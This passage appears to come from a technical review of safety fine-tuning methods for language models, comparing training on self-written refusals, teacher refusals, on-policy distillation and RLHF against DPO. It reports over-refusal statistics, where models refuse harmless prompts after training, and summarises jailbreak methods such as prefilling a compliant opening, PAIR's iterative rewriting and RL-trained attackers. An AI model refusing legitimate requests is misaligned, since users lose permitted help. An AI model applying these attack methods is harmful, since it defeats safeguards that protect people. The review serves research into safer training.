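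The perplexity of the training data also does not reliably predict the safety tax. For Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1 had a perplexity of 7.35, compared with 1.55 for the model's own refusals. Yet the model's reasoning accuracy, which was 64.9% before training, was 65.0% after training on STAR-1 and 64.4% after ThinkSafe, which uses the model's own refusals.

The training method may explain why STAR-1 did so little damage. Lee and colleagues used a low learning rate and LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Huang and colleagues updated all the weights at a learning rate five times higher.

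### Rewriting the same refusals

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the content of refusals written by another model but changed the wording. They had s1.1-7B restate each piece of thinking and each answer in its own words, and kept the original if a restatement ran too long or commented on the rewriting task. They then trained s1.1-7B separately on the original and reworded versions with identical settings, updating all the weights. Before this training, the model's reasoning accuracy was 57.8%, and 38.3% of its responses to harmful requests were safe.

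| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost reasoning but didn't improve these safety scores. Most of DirectRefusal's small decline came from WildJailbreak, where safe responses fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, safe responses on the same benchmark fell from 91.6% to 82.0%, while average reasoning accuracy rose from 47.0% to 60.1%. In one case rewriting did improve safety. With STAR-1, it reduced harmful answers on another benchmark, BeaverTails, from 17.1% to 4.8%.

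Authorship may not explain all of the recovered reasoning. Rewriting helped most with the two repetitive datasets. DirectRefusal reuses the same thinking passage, and R1-ACT follows the same three steps for every request. STAR-1, whose reasoning is more varied, gained only 3.4 points. Any model that rewrote a repetitive dataset would probably make it more varied, so having a different model do the rewriting would help separate the effect of authorship from the effect of variety.

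The source of the answers to harmless prompts also matters. López-Ávila and colleagues combined their political refusals with about 5,000 harmless prompts from SafeChain, using either SafeChain's answers or Qwen3-8B's own. Over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% with SafeChain's answers and 5.2% with Qwen3-8B's. With a second version of the refusals, the rates were 25.2% and 4.4%. Harmful responses were modestly more common with Qwen3-8B's answers.

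This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of prefixes. On harmless prompts, the training pulled the model's next-token probabilities back toward their original values at every point in the text, rather than teaching the model to copy the answer. The target was therefore the original model in both cases, and the source of the answers determined only the prefixes where the correction took place. Correcting the model on its own prefixes protected its helpfulness better than correcting it on SafeChain's. This result calls for caution because López-Ávila and colleagues had checked that the model's own answers weren't refusals but hadn't checked SafeChain's, and because over-refusal in other runs differed by up to 8 points between random seeds.

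### When the teacher's refusals worked better

On R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 beat ThinkSafe on safety. Its combined rate of harmful responses and refusals of harmless prompts was 13.6%, against 19.1% for ThinkSafe. The gap was larger for harmful responses alone, which averaged 14.1% after STAR-1 and 24.9% after ThinkSafe. On StrongReject, the rates were 3.5% and 26.5%. But STAR-1 also made the model refuse 12.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% after ThinkSafe, and lowered its reasoning accuracy from 67.7% to 64.5%, while ThinkSafe left it almost unchanged. STAR-1 may have reduced harmful responses more because the teacher's policy-based reasoning covered harms that R1-Distill-8B explained poorly in its own refusals.

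The number and choice of examples can also change the result. SafePath trains a model only to begin its thinking with "Let's think about safety first" when a request is harmful. With its original 400 examples, Qwen3-8B had a combined rate of 20.7%. The rate fell to 11.5% when Lee and colleagues kept the same target sentence but used ThinkSafe's much larger set of requests. The main comparison has a similar imbalance, with 40,000 examples in SafeChain and 1,000 in STAR-1.

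Training examples also differ in whether they contain thinking. Lee and colleagues removed the thinking from ThinkSafe's refusals and left the harmless answers intact. The combined rate for R1-Distill-7B rose from 29.5% to 44.4%, about where it had been before training. Qwen3-4B's reasoning accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. The model had written these refusals itself, so the damage did not come from using another model's refusals. On Qwen3-0.6B, removing the thinking made the model slightly safer, though it still reasoned worse.

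### Answers from older models

Developers often reuse training responses that an earlier model wrote. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with this. The responses may follow rules that the developer has since changed, and they may be worse than the current model could write.

Irpan and colleagues used an alternative from earlier work, which takes the current model's answer to a plain request and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt adds a jailbreak or a hint that the user believes something false. They compared this with training on answers from older models. These answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo for the false beliefs, which test sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), and from the previous generation of Gemma or Gemini for jailbreaks. The comparison is therefore between the model's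 own answers and an older model's, rather than between new and old samples from the same model.

On sycophancy, every model did better when trained on its own answers, apart from one tie on the sycophancy score itself. The jailbreak results were mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash was significantly more willing to answer harmless prompts from WildJailbreak after training on Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers than after training on its own. Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may have been too recent for its answers to do much harm. However, training on the older model's answers consistently led to lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

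For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when a jailbreak was added, which is nearly the opposite of SafeChain's five-answer filter. Around a thousand examples selected this way were enough to cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's attack success rate on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%, although the model also refused more harmless requests.

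A small student experiment used ordinary data instead of refusals, training Llama-3.2-1B on answers to 6,000 everyday prompts. The answers came either from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet or from Llama itself. Training on Llama's own answers slightly raised its alignment and coherence scores, as judged by GPT-4o, while training on the other models' answers left alignment about the same and lowered coherence. The test used open-ended questions, so it doesn't show whether the model would refuse harmful requests more often.

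### Harmful requests outside the training set

A model can learn to refuse new harmful requests from very few examples, even if another model wrote them. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on just ten examples from STAR-1, safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.2%, almost the same as with all 1,000. But the share of harmless XSTest prompts it didn't refuse fell from 100% to 30.2%. Much of its apparent safety must have come from refusing prompts that sounded dangerous, whether or not they were.

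Training on the model's own refusals can have the same effect. In one run, López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on its own refusals of political requests, with no harmless examples. Its rate of harmful responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, so refusal had spread well beyond politics. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

ThinkSafe's results on Qwen3-8B are more convincing because harmful responses fell while over-refusal stayed near 1%. ThinkSafe reuses SafeChain's requests, which come from the WildJailbreak collection, so WildJailbreak is a weaker test of new requests than the other benchmarks. On HarmBench, a separate collection, the harmful-response rate fell from 35.1% to 9.1%. The instruction probably contributed a large part of this improvement. Lee and colleagues' exchange experiments suggest that a safer model's refusals could sometimes have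 taught the student more.

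## Teacher feedback on responses sampled during training

In the comparisons so far, the model or its teacher wrote every refusal before training began. In on-policy distillation, the model writes new responses throughout training, and a teacher scores every token. This can take many times longer than training on a stored dataset. The extra time is worthwhile only if the model learns something from fresh responses that it can't learn from a stored set of its own.

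### The training loop

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, adapted the idea behind DAgger to language models. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The current student writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The teacher computes its own next-token probabilities after every prefix of those responses.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at all of these positions.
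4. The updated student writes responses to the next batch.

For a student $\pi_\theta$ and a teacher $\pi_T$, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, for example by forward or reverse KL. The update treats the sampled responses as fixed text. It changes what the student writes after each prefix, but it doesn't reward the student for steering towards prefixes where the two models already agree.

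Agarwal and colleagues trained student models with 77 to 800 million parameters on responses the students sampled themselves, with feedback from a teacher of about 3 billion parameters. On summarization, translation and arithmetic, the students improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as with standard distillation.

In the forged-prescription example, this feedback could teach the student to recover after opening with "Sure". The student initially opens that way 30% of the time, so the teacher can correct what comes next in about 300 of every 1,000 responses. Once training has cut the rate to 1%, only about ten in 1,000 responses offer that practice, so the student gets most of it early in training. A stored set of 1,000 responses from the starting model would still contain about 300 such openings throughout training.

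In safety training, the teacher is often a copy of the student with extra text in its prompt. This text can be an instruction to refuse, a set of safety principles (*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation*, 2026), or a written policy (*PolicyAlign*, 2026).

### A teacher with a refusal instruction

Fu and colleagues' OPSA method gives a safety instruction only to the teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model. For harmful requests, the instruction is to give only a brief refusal. For harmless requests, it states that the request is safe and that the teacher must not refuse. The loss weights forward and reverse KL equally.

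The student can learn only if the instruction changes the teacher's behavior. To choose an instruction, Fu and colleagues define the teacher flip rate as the share of harmful requests that the teacher answers harmfully without the instruction but safely with it. They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions, then trained three small models with each of three instructions that covered the range of flip rates. In every model, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful responses after training. Qwen3-0.6B still answered 73% of HarmBench requests harmfully after training with a mild instruction that had a flip rate of 11%, compared with 5% after training with a strict one that had a flip rate of 77.5%.

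In Fu and colleagues' detailed results, over-refusal rose sharply on one of the two tests, although they conclude that it did not rise with the flip rate. On harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% after training with the mild instruction and 23.5% after training with the strict one. Refusals rose similarly in the other two models, from 0% to 19% and from 4% to 17%. Some of the added safety therefore came from refusing more prompts of all kinds, including harmless ones.

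The flip rate has two other weaknesses. Fu and colleagues measured it on HarmBench, which is also one of their test sets, so the instruction they chose may be partly fitted to that test. They also measured it only on responses that the teacher wrote from the beginning. In training, the teacher has to continue from whatever the student wrote, and a high flip rate doesn't show that the teacher would switch to refusing after the student has written "Sure".

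For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues retrained ThinkSafe, which runs SFT on a model's own stored refusals. They used the same source of prompts for both methods and updated all the weights, which made ThinkSafe stronger than its original LoRA version. The table gives average percentages for harmful responses on three benchmarks, refusals of harmless prompts on two, and reasoning and coding accuracy on five.

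| Model | Harmful, ThinkSafe | Harmful, OPSA | Over-refusal, ThinkSafe | Over-refusal, OPSA | Reasoning, ThinkSafe | Reasoning, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 6.4 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0 | 32.3 | 13.9 | 6.3 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

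On a safety score that combines harmful responses with over-refusal, OPSA was 4.0 points better on average. Its lead was largest on the two smallest models and only 0.3 points on Qwen3-8B. It was also 3.0 points better on reasoning, but more than half of that came from HumanEval, a coding benchmark where it led by 8.7 points. It led by 0.9 and 1.5 points on the two mathematics benchmarks.

Besides using fresh responses, OPSA gives more detailed feedback than ThinkSafe. It also instructs its teacher not to refuse harmless requests, whereas ThinkSafe's answers to harmless requests come from the model without any instruction. This difference could explain why OPSA refused fewer harmless prompts on four of the five models.

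The choice of divergence also matters. When Fu and colleagues used only forward KL on Qwen3-0.6B, harmful responses fell from 15.4% to 11.8% and over-refusal rose from 6.4% to 10.3%. That change in harmful responses is as large as the gap between OPSA and ThinkSafe on the same model. Still, OPSA beat ThinkSafe on both measures with forward KL, reverse KL or the mix.

OPSA also kept its advantage with very little data. Fu and colleagues trained two small models on 8 to 128 harmful prompts with varying numbers of harmless ones, and OPSA scored better on safety in 46 of 48 comparisons. Sampling during training may help here because the student generates a new response each time a prompt comes up, while a stored dataset repeats the same one.

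### What the teacher corrects, and where

Fu and colleagues attribute these results to the few tokens that determine whether a model complies. The instructed and uninstructed copies of Qwen3-0.6B differed mostly in the opening tokens, especially in words such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly" and in formatting that often begins a full answer, such as a title or bold text. ThinkSafe reduced the difference for several of the opening words but left much of it for the formatting, while OPSA reduced both.

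SFT weights every token of a refusal equally, including the many that have nothing to do with the decision to refuse. A divergence loss has little effect where student and teacher already agree, so training concentrates on the tokens where they differ. But this benefit comes from the teacher's detailed feedback and would apply equally to stored responses. The measurement also favors OPSA because it uses the distance from an instructed copy like the one OPSA trains the student to match. A shorter distance confirms that the training worked as intended, but it isn't independent evidence of why the model became safer.

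The disagreement between teacher and student fades after about the thirtieth token. A teacher that would still refuse in the middle of a harmful answer would disagree strongly with the student there, so the fading suggests that the teacher often continues the answer once it is under way, rather than that later tokens no longer matter for safety. *EOPSA* describes this as a collapse of the teacher's feedback on unsafe prefixes. If so, on-policy distillation teaches the student a good deal about how to begin a response but much less about how to stop a harmful one partway through.

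Two of the attacks that Fu and colleagues tested fit this account. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the response. In this test, the attacker supplied an opening line of the model's reasoning in which the model appears to decide to give clear instructions. In the other attack, PAIR, a second model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies and a judge's scores. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

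| Model | Prefilling, ThinkSafe | Prefilling, OPSA | PAIR, ThinkSafe | PAIR, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7 | 2.3 | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 14.3 | 3.6 | 34.8 | 25.8 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 8.2 | 0.4 | 18.0 | 20.5 |

OPSA resisted prefilling better than ThinkSafe on every model. ThinkSafe's stored refusals come from a model that had been told to refuse, so they rarely begin with a willingness to help. OPSA's student writes such beginnings itself, at least early in training, and the teacher corrects it from there. The attack prefilled only one short line, well within the part of the response where the teacher's feedback is strong.

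OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against PAIR, which changes the prompt. Against a collection of 113 human-written jailbreaks, OPSA did better on all three Qwen models but worse on both R1-Distill models, and the attack success rate on the larger R1-Distill model rose from 10.8% to 20.9%. Persuasively rewording the requests made little difference to which method did better.

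Average success rates can also hide large differences. On Qwen3-8B, the human-written jailbreaks succeeded in 1.4% of attempts after ThinkSafe and 0.7% after OPSA. But with 339 attempts per request, at least one succeeded for 91% of requests after ThinkSafe and for 62% after OPSA.

### A teacher that sees a cleaner prompt

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, give the teacher a different advantage. The student sees a prompt with something misleading in it, such as a jailbreak or a user's wrong guess at the answer. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, sees the prompt without it. Irpan and colleagues had used such pairs for SFT, with the model's stored answer to the clean prompt as the target. Here, the student answers the misleading prompt itself, and each token $y_t$ gets the score

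$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the student's prompt and $x$ the teacher's. Suppose a user insists that the answer is C. If the student then gives C a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is $\log 12$, or about 2.5, and the update makes C less likely.

Han and colleagues tested sycophancy on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On average, the three models chose the suggested answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after on-policy training. These figures understate the difference between the two methods, because the models would have picked the same wrong answer 5 to 6% of the time without any suggestion. The suggestion itself added 9.7 percentage points before training, 5.5 after SFT and 2.4 after on-policy training. SFT removed a little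 over two-fifths of the suggestion's effect, and on-policy training removed three-quarters.

For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on others. The two methods did about equally well against a fixed set of jailbreaks, with at most 4% succeeding against any trained model. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. Each attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts for each of 83 new requests. The table also gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

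| Model | Attack success: untrained | SFT | On-policy | GPQA: untrained | SFT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |

These per-model figures come from the paper's appendix. Its abstract, introduction and results section give conflicting averages for attacks on the SFT models, ranging from about 5% to 87%.

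The SFT version of gpt-oss-20b resisted every attack, but its GPQA score was far below the 25% that guessing would give. A model this damaged probably can't write useful instructions for anything, harmful or not. On-policy training mostly avoided this damage, but it still lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 19 points on GPQA and about 22 on mathematics, where SFT did only slightly worse.

The third test measured whether a model volunteers a warning when a question involves a hidden danger. For example, a request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old should prompt a warning about choking. During training, the teacher's prompt stated the relevant safety fact, but the student's didn't. The training questions covered medicine, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, while the test questions covered animals, children and the outdoors, so a model had to bring up facts that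 weren't part of the training to do well. On-policy training beat SFT on two of three models and matched it on the third. Llama-3.1-8B also became more likely to refuse safe questions on the same topics.

This is some of the best evidence that on-policy training teaches safety that carries over to new situations, but the two methods used different training settings. In the jailbreak experiments, SFT used a learning rate ten times higher on all three models, which could explain much of the damage to other abilities. SFT also had one stored answer per prompt, while the on-policy student wrote three to eight each time. In the sycophancy experiments, SFT on two of the models used about 5,000 distinct answers, while on-policy training sampled about 57,000.

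A teacher that is a copy of the student should be close to realizable, so the theory predicts that SFT would do about as well with enough samples and successful training. Only the tie on fixed jailbreaks fits this prediction. But these experiments can't refute it, because they used so few stored answers and such different learning rates.

### Safety that lasts through later fine-tuning

*Can Native Safety Travel?* tests whether on-policy distillation can pass on safety that survives further training. The teacher is SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into pretraining by rewriting unsafe web pages and adding refusals. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, had ordinary pretraining. The student wrote responses to prompts from SafeLM's safety data and the teacher scored them, while SFT on ordinary instructions and safety examples preserved the student's other abilities. The researchers then fine-tuned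 each model on GSM8K's school math problems and measured attack success again, averaged over four sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before mathematics training | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Student, ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Student, on-policy, teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Student, safety-pretrained teacher's own responses | 0.3% | 15.5% |
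| Student, on-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The last two students looked equally safe before the mathematics training, so an ordinary safety test would not have shown the difference between them. The student of an ordinary safety-trained teacher lost as much safety as the others, so on-policy training alone wasn't enough to make safety last. The student whose safety lasted best also kept an average accuracy of 48% on general benchmarks, compared with 27% for the safety-pretrained model.

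However, the researchers used reverse KL for on-policy distillation and forward KL when the teacher wrote the responses. This difference may also explain part of the gap, since Piskorz and colleagues found that the direction of the KL divergence could matter more than who wrote the responses.

The protection also had limits. The researchers replaced some of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the models on a different set of harmful questions. With 10% harmful data, attack success was 51% for the on-policy student and 57% for the model with ordinary safety training. From 20% upwards, attack success was about the same for these two models, while it was still 23% for the safety-pretrained model. Distillation also worked less well for students from another model family. After mathematics training, attack success was 11.6% for the distilled Llama-3.2-3B and 18.7%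 for the version with ordinary safety training. The researchers didn't test training on the teacher's own responses with that model, so this result doesn't show what on-policy sampling contributed.

### Fresh responses or detailed feedback

Each of these comparisons changes something besides the source of the responses. Lee and colleagues ran a comparison on Qwen3-0.6B that helps to separate the causes. In their version of on-policy self-distillation, the teacher had ThinkSafe's refusal instruction for harmful requests and no instruction for harmless ones. They also tried ThinkSafe with one change, training the student to match the starting model's full next-token probabilities on the stored harmless answers instead of the single token in the text. The combined rate again covers harmful responses and over-refusal, so lower is better.

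| Training | Combined rate | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe with full probabilities on harmless answers | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |

Stored responses nearly matched fresh ones on safety and took about a twelfth of the time. Adding detailed feedback on harmless answers gave the best safety of the three and closed nearly all the gap in reasoning, without sampling during training. In this experiment, the full probabilities improved safety more than the fresh responses.

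Fu and colleagues found a much larger advantage for on-policy training on the same model, 5.5 points on their safety score. They updated all the weights, while Lee and colleagues used LoRA. Fu and colleagues also chose the refusal instruction by its flip rate, added an instruction for harmless requests and used a different divergence. Any of these differences could have widened the gap.

Baseten's *Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026) is a more direct attempt to separate the two causes. It is a blog post from a company that sells infrastructure for running AI models. The researchers gave a teacher copy of Qwen3-4B a written constitution, adapted from the one that Anthropic uses for Claude, and trained the student on prompts about violence and privacy violations. They compared four kinds of training:

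- The student wrote the responses and the teacher scored each token.
- The teacher wrote the responses, with the same scoring formula.
- The student wrote the responses and another model gave each one a single score, for reinforcement learning.
- The student wrote and revised its own responses, then trained on them with SFT.

The test used nonsensical questions that a model should challenge. Only training with detailed feedback on the student's own responses improved on the starting model, and it didn't make the model refuse similar questions that made sense. This suggests that detailed feedback and the student's own responses work best together. But the test covered only one small model and 50 questions, none of them about harmful requests.

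The scoring formula also has a different effect when the teacher writes the responses. Each token's score is the teacher's log probability minus the student's. Updates based on this score reduce the reverse KL on average when the student samples the tokens, but they no longer follow the gradient of that divergence when the teacher does. Training on teacher-written responses therefore changed the objective as well as the prefixes.

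A cleaner test keeps the full distributions and changes only whether the teacher or the student writes the prefix. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia et al., 2026) ran this test while teaching a model new facts from Wikipedia articles. The teacher was a copy of the model with the article in its prompt, and the loss was forward KL in both cases. The student reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth as much training text when it trained on the teacher's responses instead of its own, but training on its own responses made it more accurate in the end.

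Talaei and colleagues traced the slow learning to the same fading seen in refusal training. On science questions, the teacher's disagreement with the student was 3.3 times larger in the first quarter of the student's responses than in the last. Once the student had drifted into generic text, the teacher mostly continued in the same way. In their method, the student writes until the two models disagree strongly, and the teacher then supplies the next token. This nearly matched on-policy accuracy with 38 to 69% fewer training tokens. In a separate test, it also caused less forgetting. Scores on general benchmarks fell by 1.4 points, compared with 4.5 for on-policy training and 6.6 for training on the teacher's responses.

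These experiments show that training on the student's own prefixes helps, but those prefixes don't have to be freshly sampled during training. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses once from the starting student and reused them throughout training. They kept the same loss function and recomputed the student's probabilities at every step. On competition mathematics, the stored responses gave better results than fresh ones for 14 of 17 pairs of student and teacher, and came within 2.6 points for the other three. For a 4-billion-parameter student learning from a 30-billion-parameter teacher, accuracy was 57.4% with stored responses and 44.9% with fresh ones.

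Training on stored student responses also worked better than training on the teacher's responses on both pairs where Zhao and colleagues compared them. So training on text the student had written helped, but continually replacing that text usually didn't. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result, in which students kept learning for hundreds of steps from a fixed set of prefixes.

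Fresh sampling did worst when the student's and teacher's lists of likely next tokens overlapped little at the start of training. The student's responses then tended to grow longer during training and less like anything the teacher would write, which made the feedback less useful. For a pair with 89% overlap, fresh and stored responses both gave 74.1%. A teacher that differs from its student only by a safety instruction probably predicts mostly the same tokens, so refusal training may be closer to the high-overlap case.

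More detailed feedback isn't always better either. In *DIAL-OPD* (2026), a small student learning mathematics from a larger teacher reached 38.4% accuracy when the teacher scored a random 80% of its tokens, compared with 30.2% when the teacher scored them all. When the student was as large as the teacher, feedback on 10% of the tokens worked nearly as well as feedback on all of them. Refusals may need feedback on even fewer tokens, because a few early ones matter most.

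For safety, the most useful missing experiment would combine OPSA's teacher with stored responses. Developers would sample the uninstructed model's responses to harmful requests once, before training, including the ones that begin with "Sure", and have the instructed teacher score them with OPSA's loss. ThinkSafe's stored data can't be used for this, because nearly all of its responses to harmful requests are refusals from the first word. If the resulting model resisted prefilling as well as OPSA's does, the benefit would come from correcting the model's own harmful openings, and developers could get it without sampling during training. If OPSA still did better, that would be much stronger evidence that fresh responses matter than any current safety comparison provides.

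## RLHF and preference training: fresh responses or fixed comparisons

In distillation, the teacher provides a target for every token, whereas in preference training a person or a model only picks the better of two finished responses. People can judge responses they couldn't have written themselves. Their judgements also show the model what to avoid, which SFT on good examples never does directly. But each judgement covers a whole response. If a response opens with "Sure", gives dangerous details and then apologizes, it gets one low score, with no indication of where it went wrong.

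RLHF is online training because the current model writes the responses it is trained on, while DPO on ready-made pairs is offline. When both start from the same human comparisons, the reward model's scores in RLHF add no new human judgements, so any advantage of online training must come from something other than extra information about what people want.

### How DPO can favor a response nobody compared

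RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO turns this formula around and treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

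$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. No other response appears in the loss.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters with an example of three responses. The starting model gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C. In the only comparison, A is preferred to B. If the trained model gives A with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which is lowest whenever $b=0$. A model that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives A. RLHF can't produce a model that gives C, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the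 starting model never gives.

Real language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero, so this made-up example gives every type of response some probability. A model answers a harmful request with a refusal 45% of the time, full instructions 45% of the time, and vague but usable hints 10% of the time. People compared only refusals and full instructions. The DPO loss is lowest when the probability of full instructions falls to zero, even if hints rise to 90%. In RLHF, the result depends on how the reward model scores the hints. With $\beta=0.5$ and rewards of 1 for refusals, −1 for instructions and 0 for hints, the best policy refuses 95% of the time and gives hints 3% of the time. If the reward model mistakenly scores hints at 1.5, their share rises to 37%. The KL penalty limits the damage from a response that nobody compared, but can't rule out that damage.

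The DPO loss allows these bad outcomes without favoring them over good ones, so which occurs depends on the network and the rest of the data. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of one response outside the pairs from 11% to 23%. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in language models. Even the chosen responses became less likely during training, especially offline. The probability of the rejected responses mostly fell further, so probability must have moved to responses that weren't in the pairs.

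### The comparisons of 2024

Xu and colleagues ran the most relevant early test for safety, training Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF. Each entry in this dataset has two responses to a question, with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. For online training they used PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. They also tried iterated DPO, in which the model writes new responses before each round and a reward model labels them. The table gives helpfulness relative to a model released with the dataset.

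| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
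| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

PPO's lead over plain DPO, 99.5% to 55.4%, exaggerates the value of fresh responses. A closer comparison is between the first round of iterated DPO and DPO on the dataset's pairs, both after the same SFT. Training on the model's own responses raised the safety rate from 71.8% to 86.7%, but it also replaced the dataset's labels with a reward model's. Choosing the pairs more carefully helped even more, and DPO on fixed data reached 95.8% when it excluded pairs of two unsafe responses and pairs of two safe ones. The first kind trains the model to prefer one harmful answer to another, and the second doesn't teach it to avoid harm.

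PPO's clearest remaining advantage was helpfulness. Fresh responses alone can't explain it, since iterated DPO also used them and scored far lower. Some of the difference may come from over-refusal, which Xu and colleagues didn't measure separately.

Their programming experiments show that online training can also fail. Untuned PPO lowered a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised the rate to 44.4%. Iterated DPO reached only 34.2%, even with almost perfect labels for its responses from test cases.

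Tang and colleagues better isolated the effect of where responses come from by using the same loss function, a relative of DPO called IPO, for both online and offline training. They trained models with 770 million parameters and used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges. On four datasets, including Anthropic's comparisons for harmlessness, online training gave higher win rates for the same KL divergence from the starting model. Its best results were also higher, although the lead was smaller on harmlessness than on summarization or helpfulness. They tuned the settings only for offline training, so tuning can't explain its worse results.

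They then saved every response and label from an online run, shuffled them, and used them for offline training. The offline model learned from the same examples as the online one, but on three of the four datasets it did little better than before. It came close to online training only on the fourth, a set of chatbot comparisons. A little shuffling did no harm, so the responses needed to come from a fairly recent version of the model, though not necessarily the latest. Offline training on better responses, in pairs written by the finished online model, also improved the starting model only slightly.

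This looks different from distillation, where stored student responses often worked as well as fresh ones. One plausible reason is that a teacher gives a target after every prefix, while a comparison only ranks two responses. Once the model's own responses no longer resemble either of those two, the ranking gives little guidance on how to improve them. But Tang and colleagues evaluated their models on prompts from the training split, so their results don't show whether online training generalizes better.

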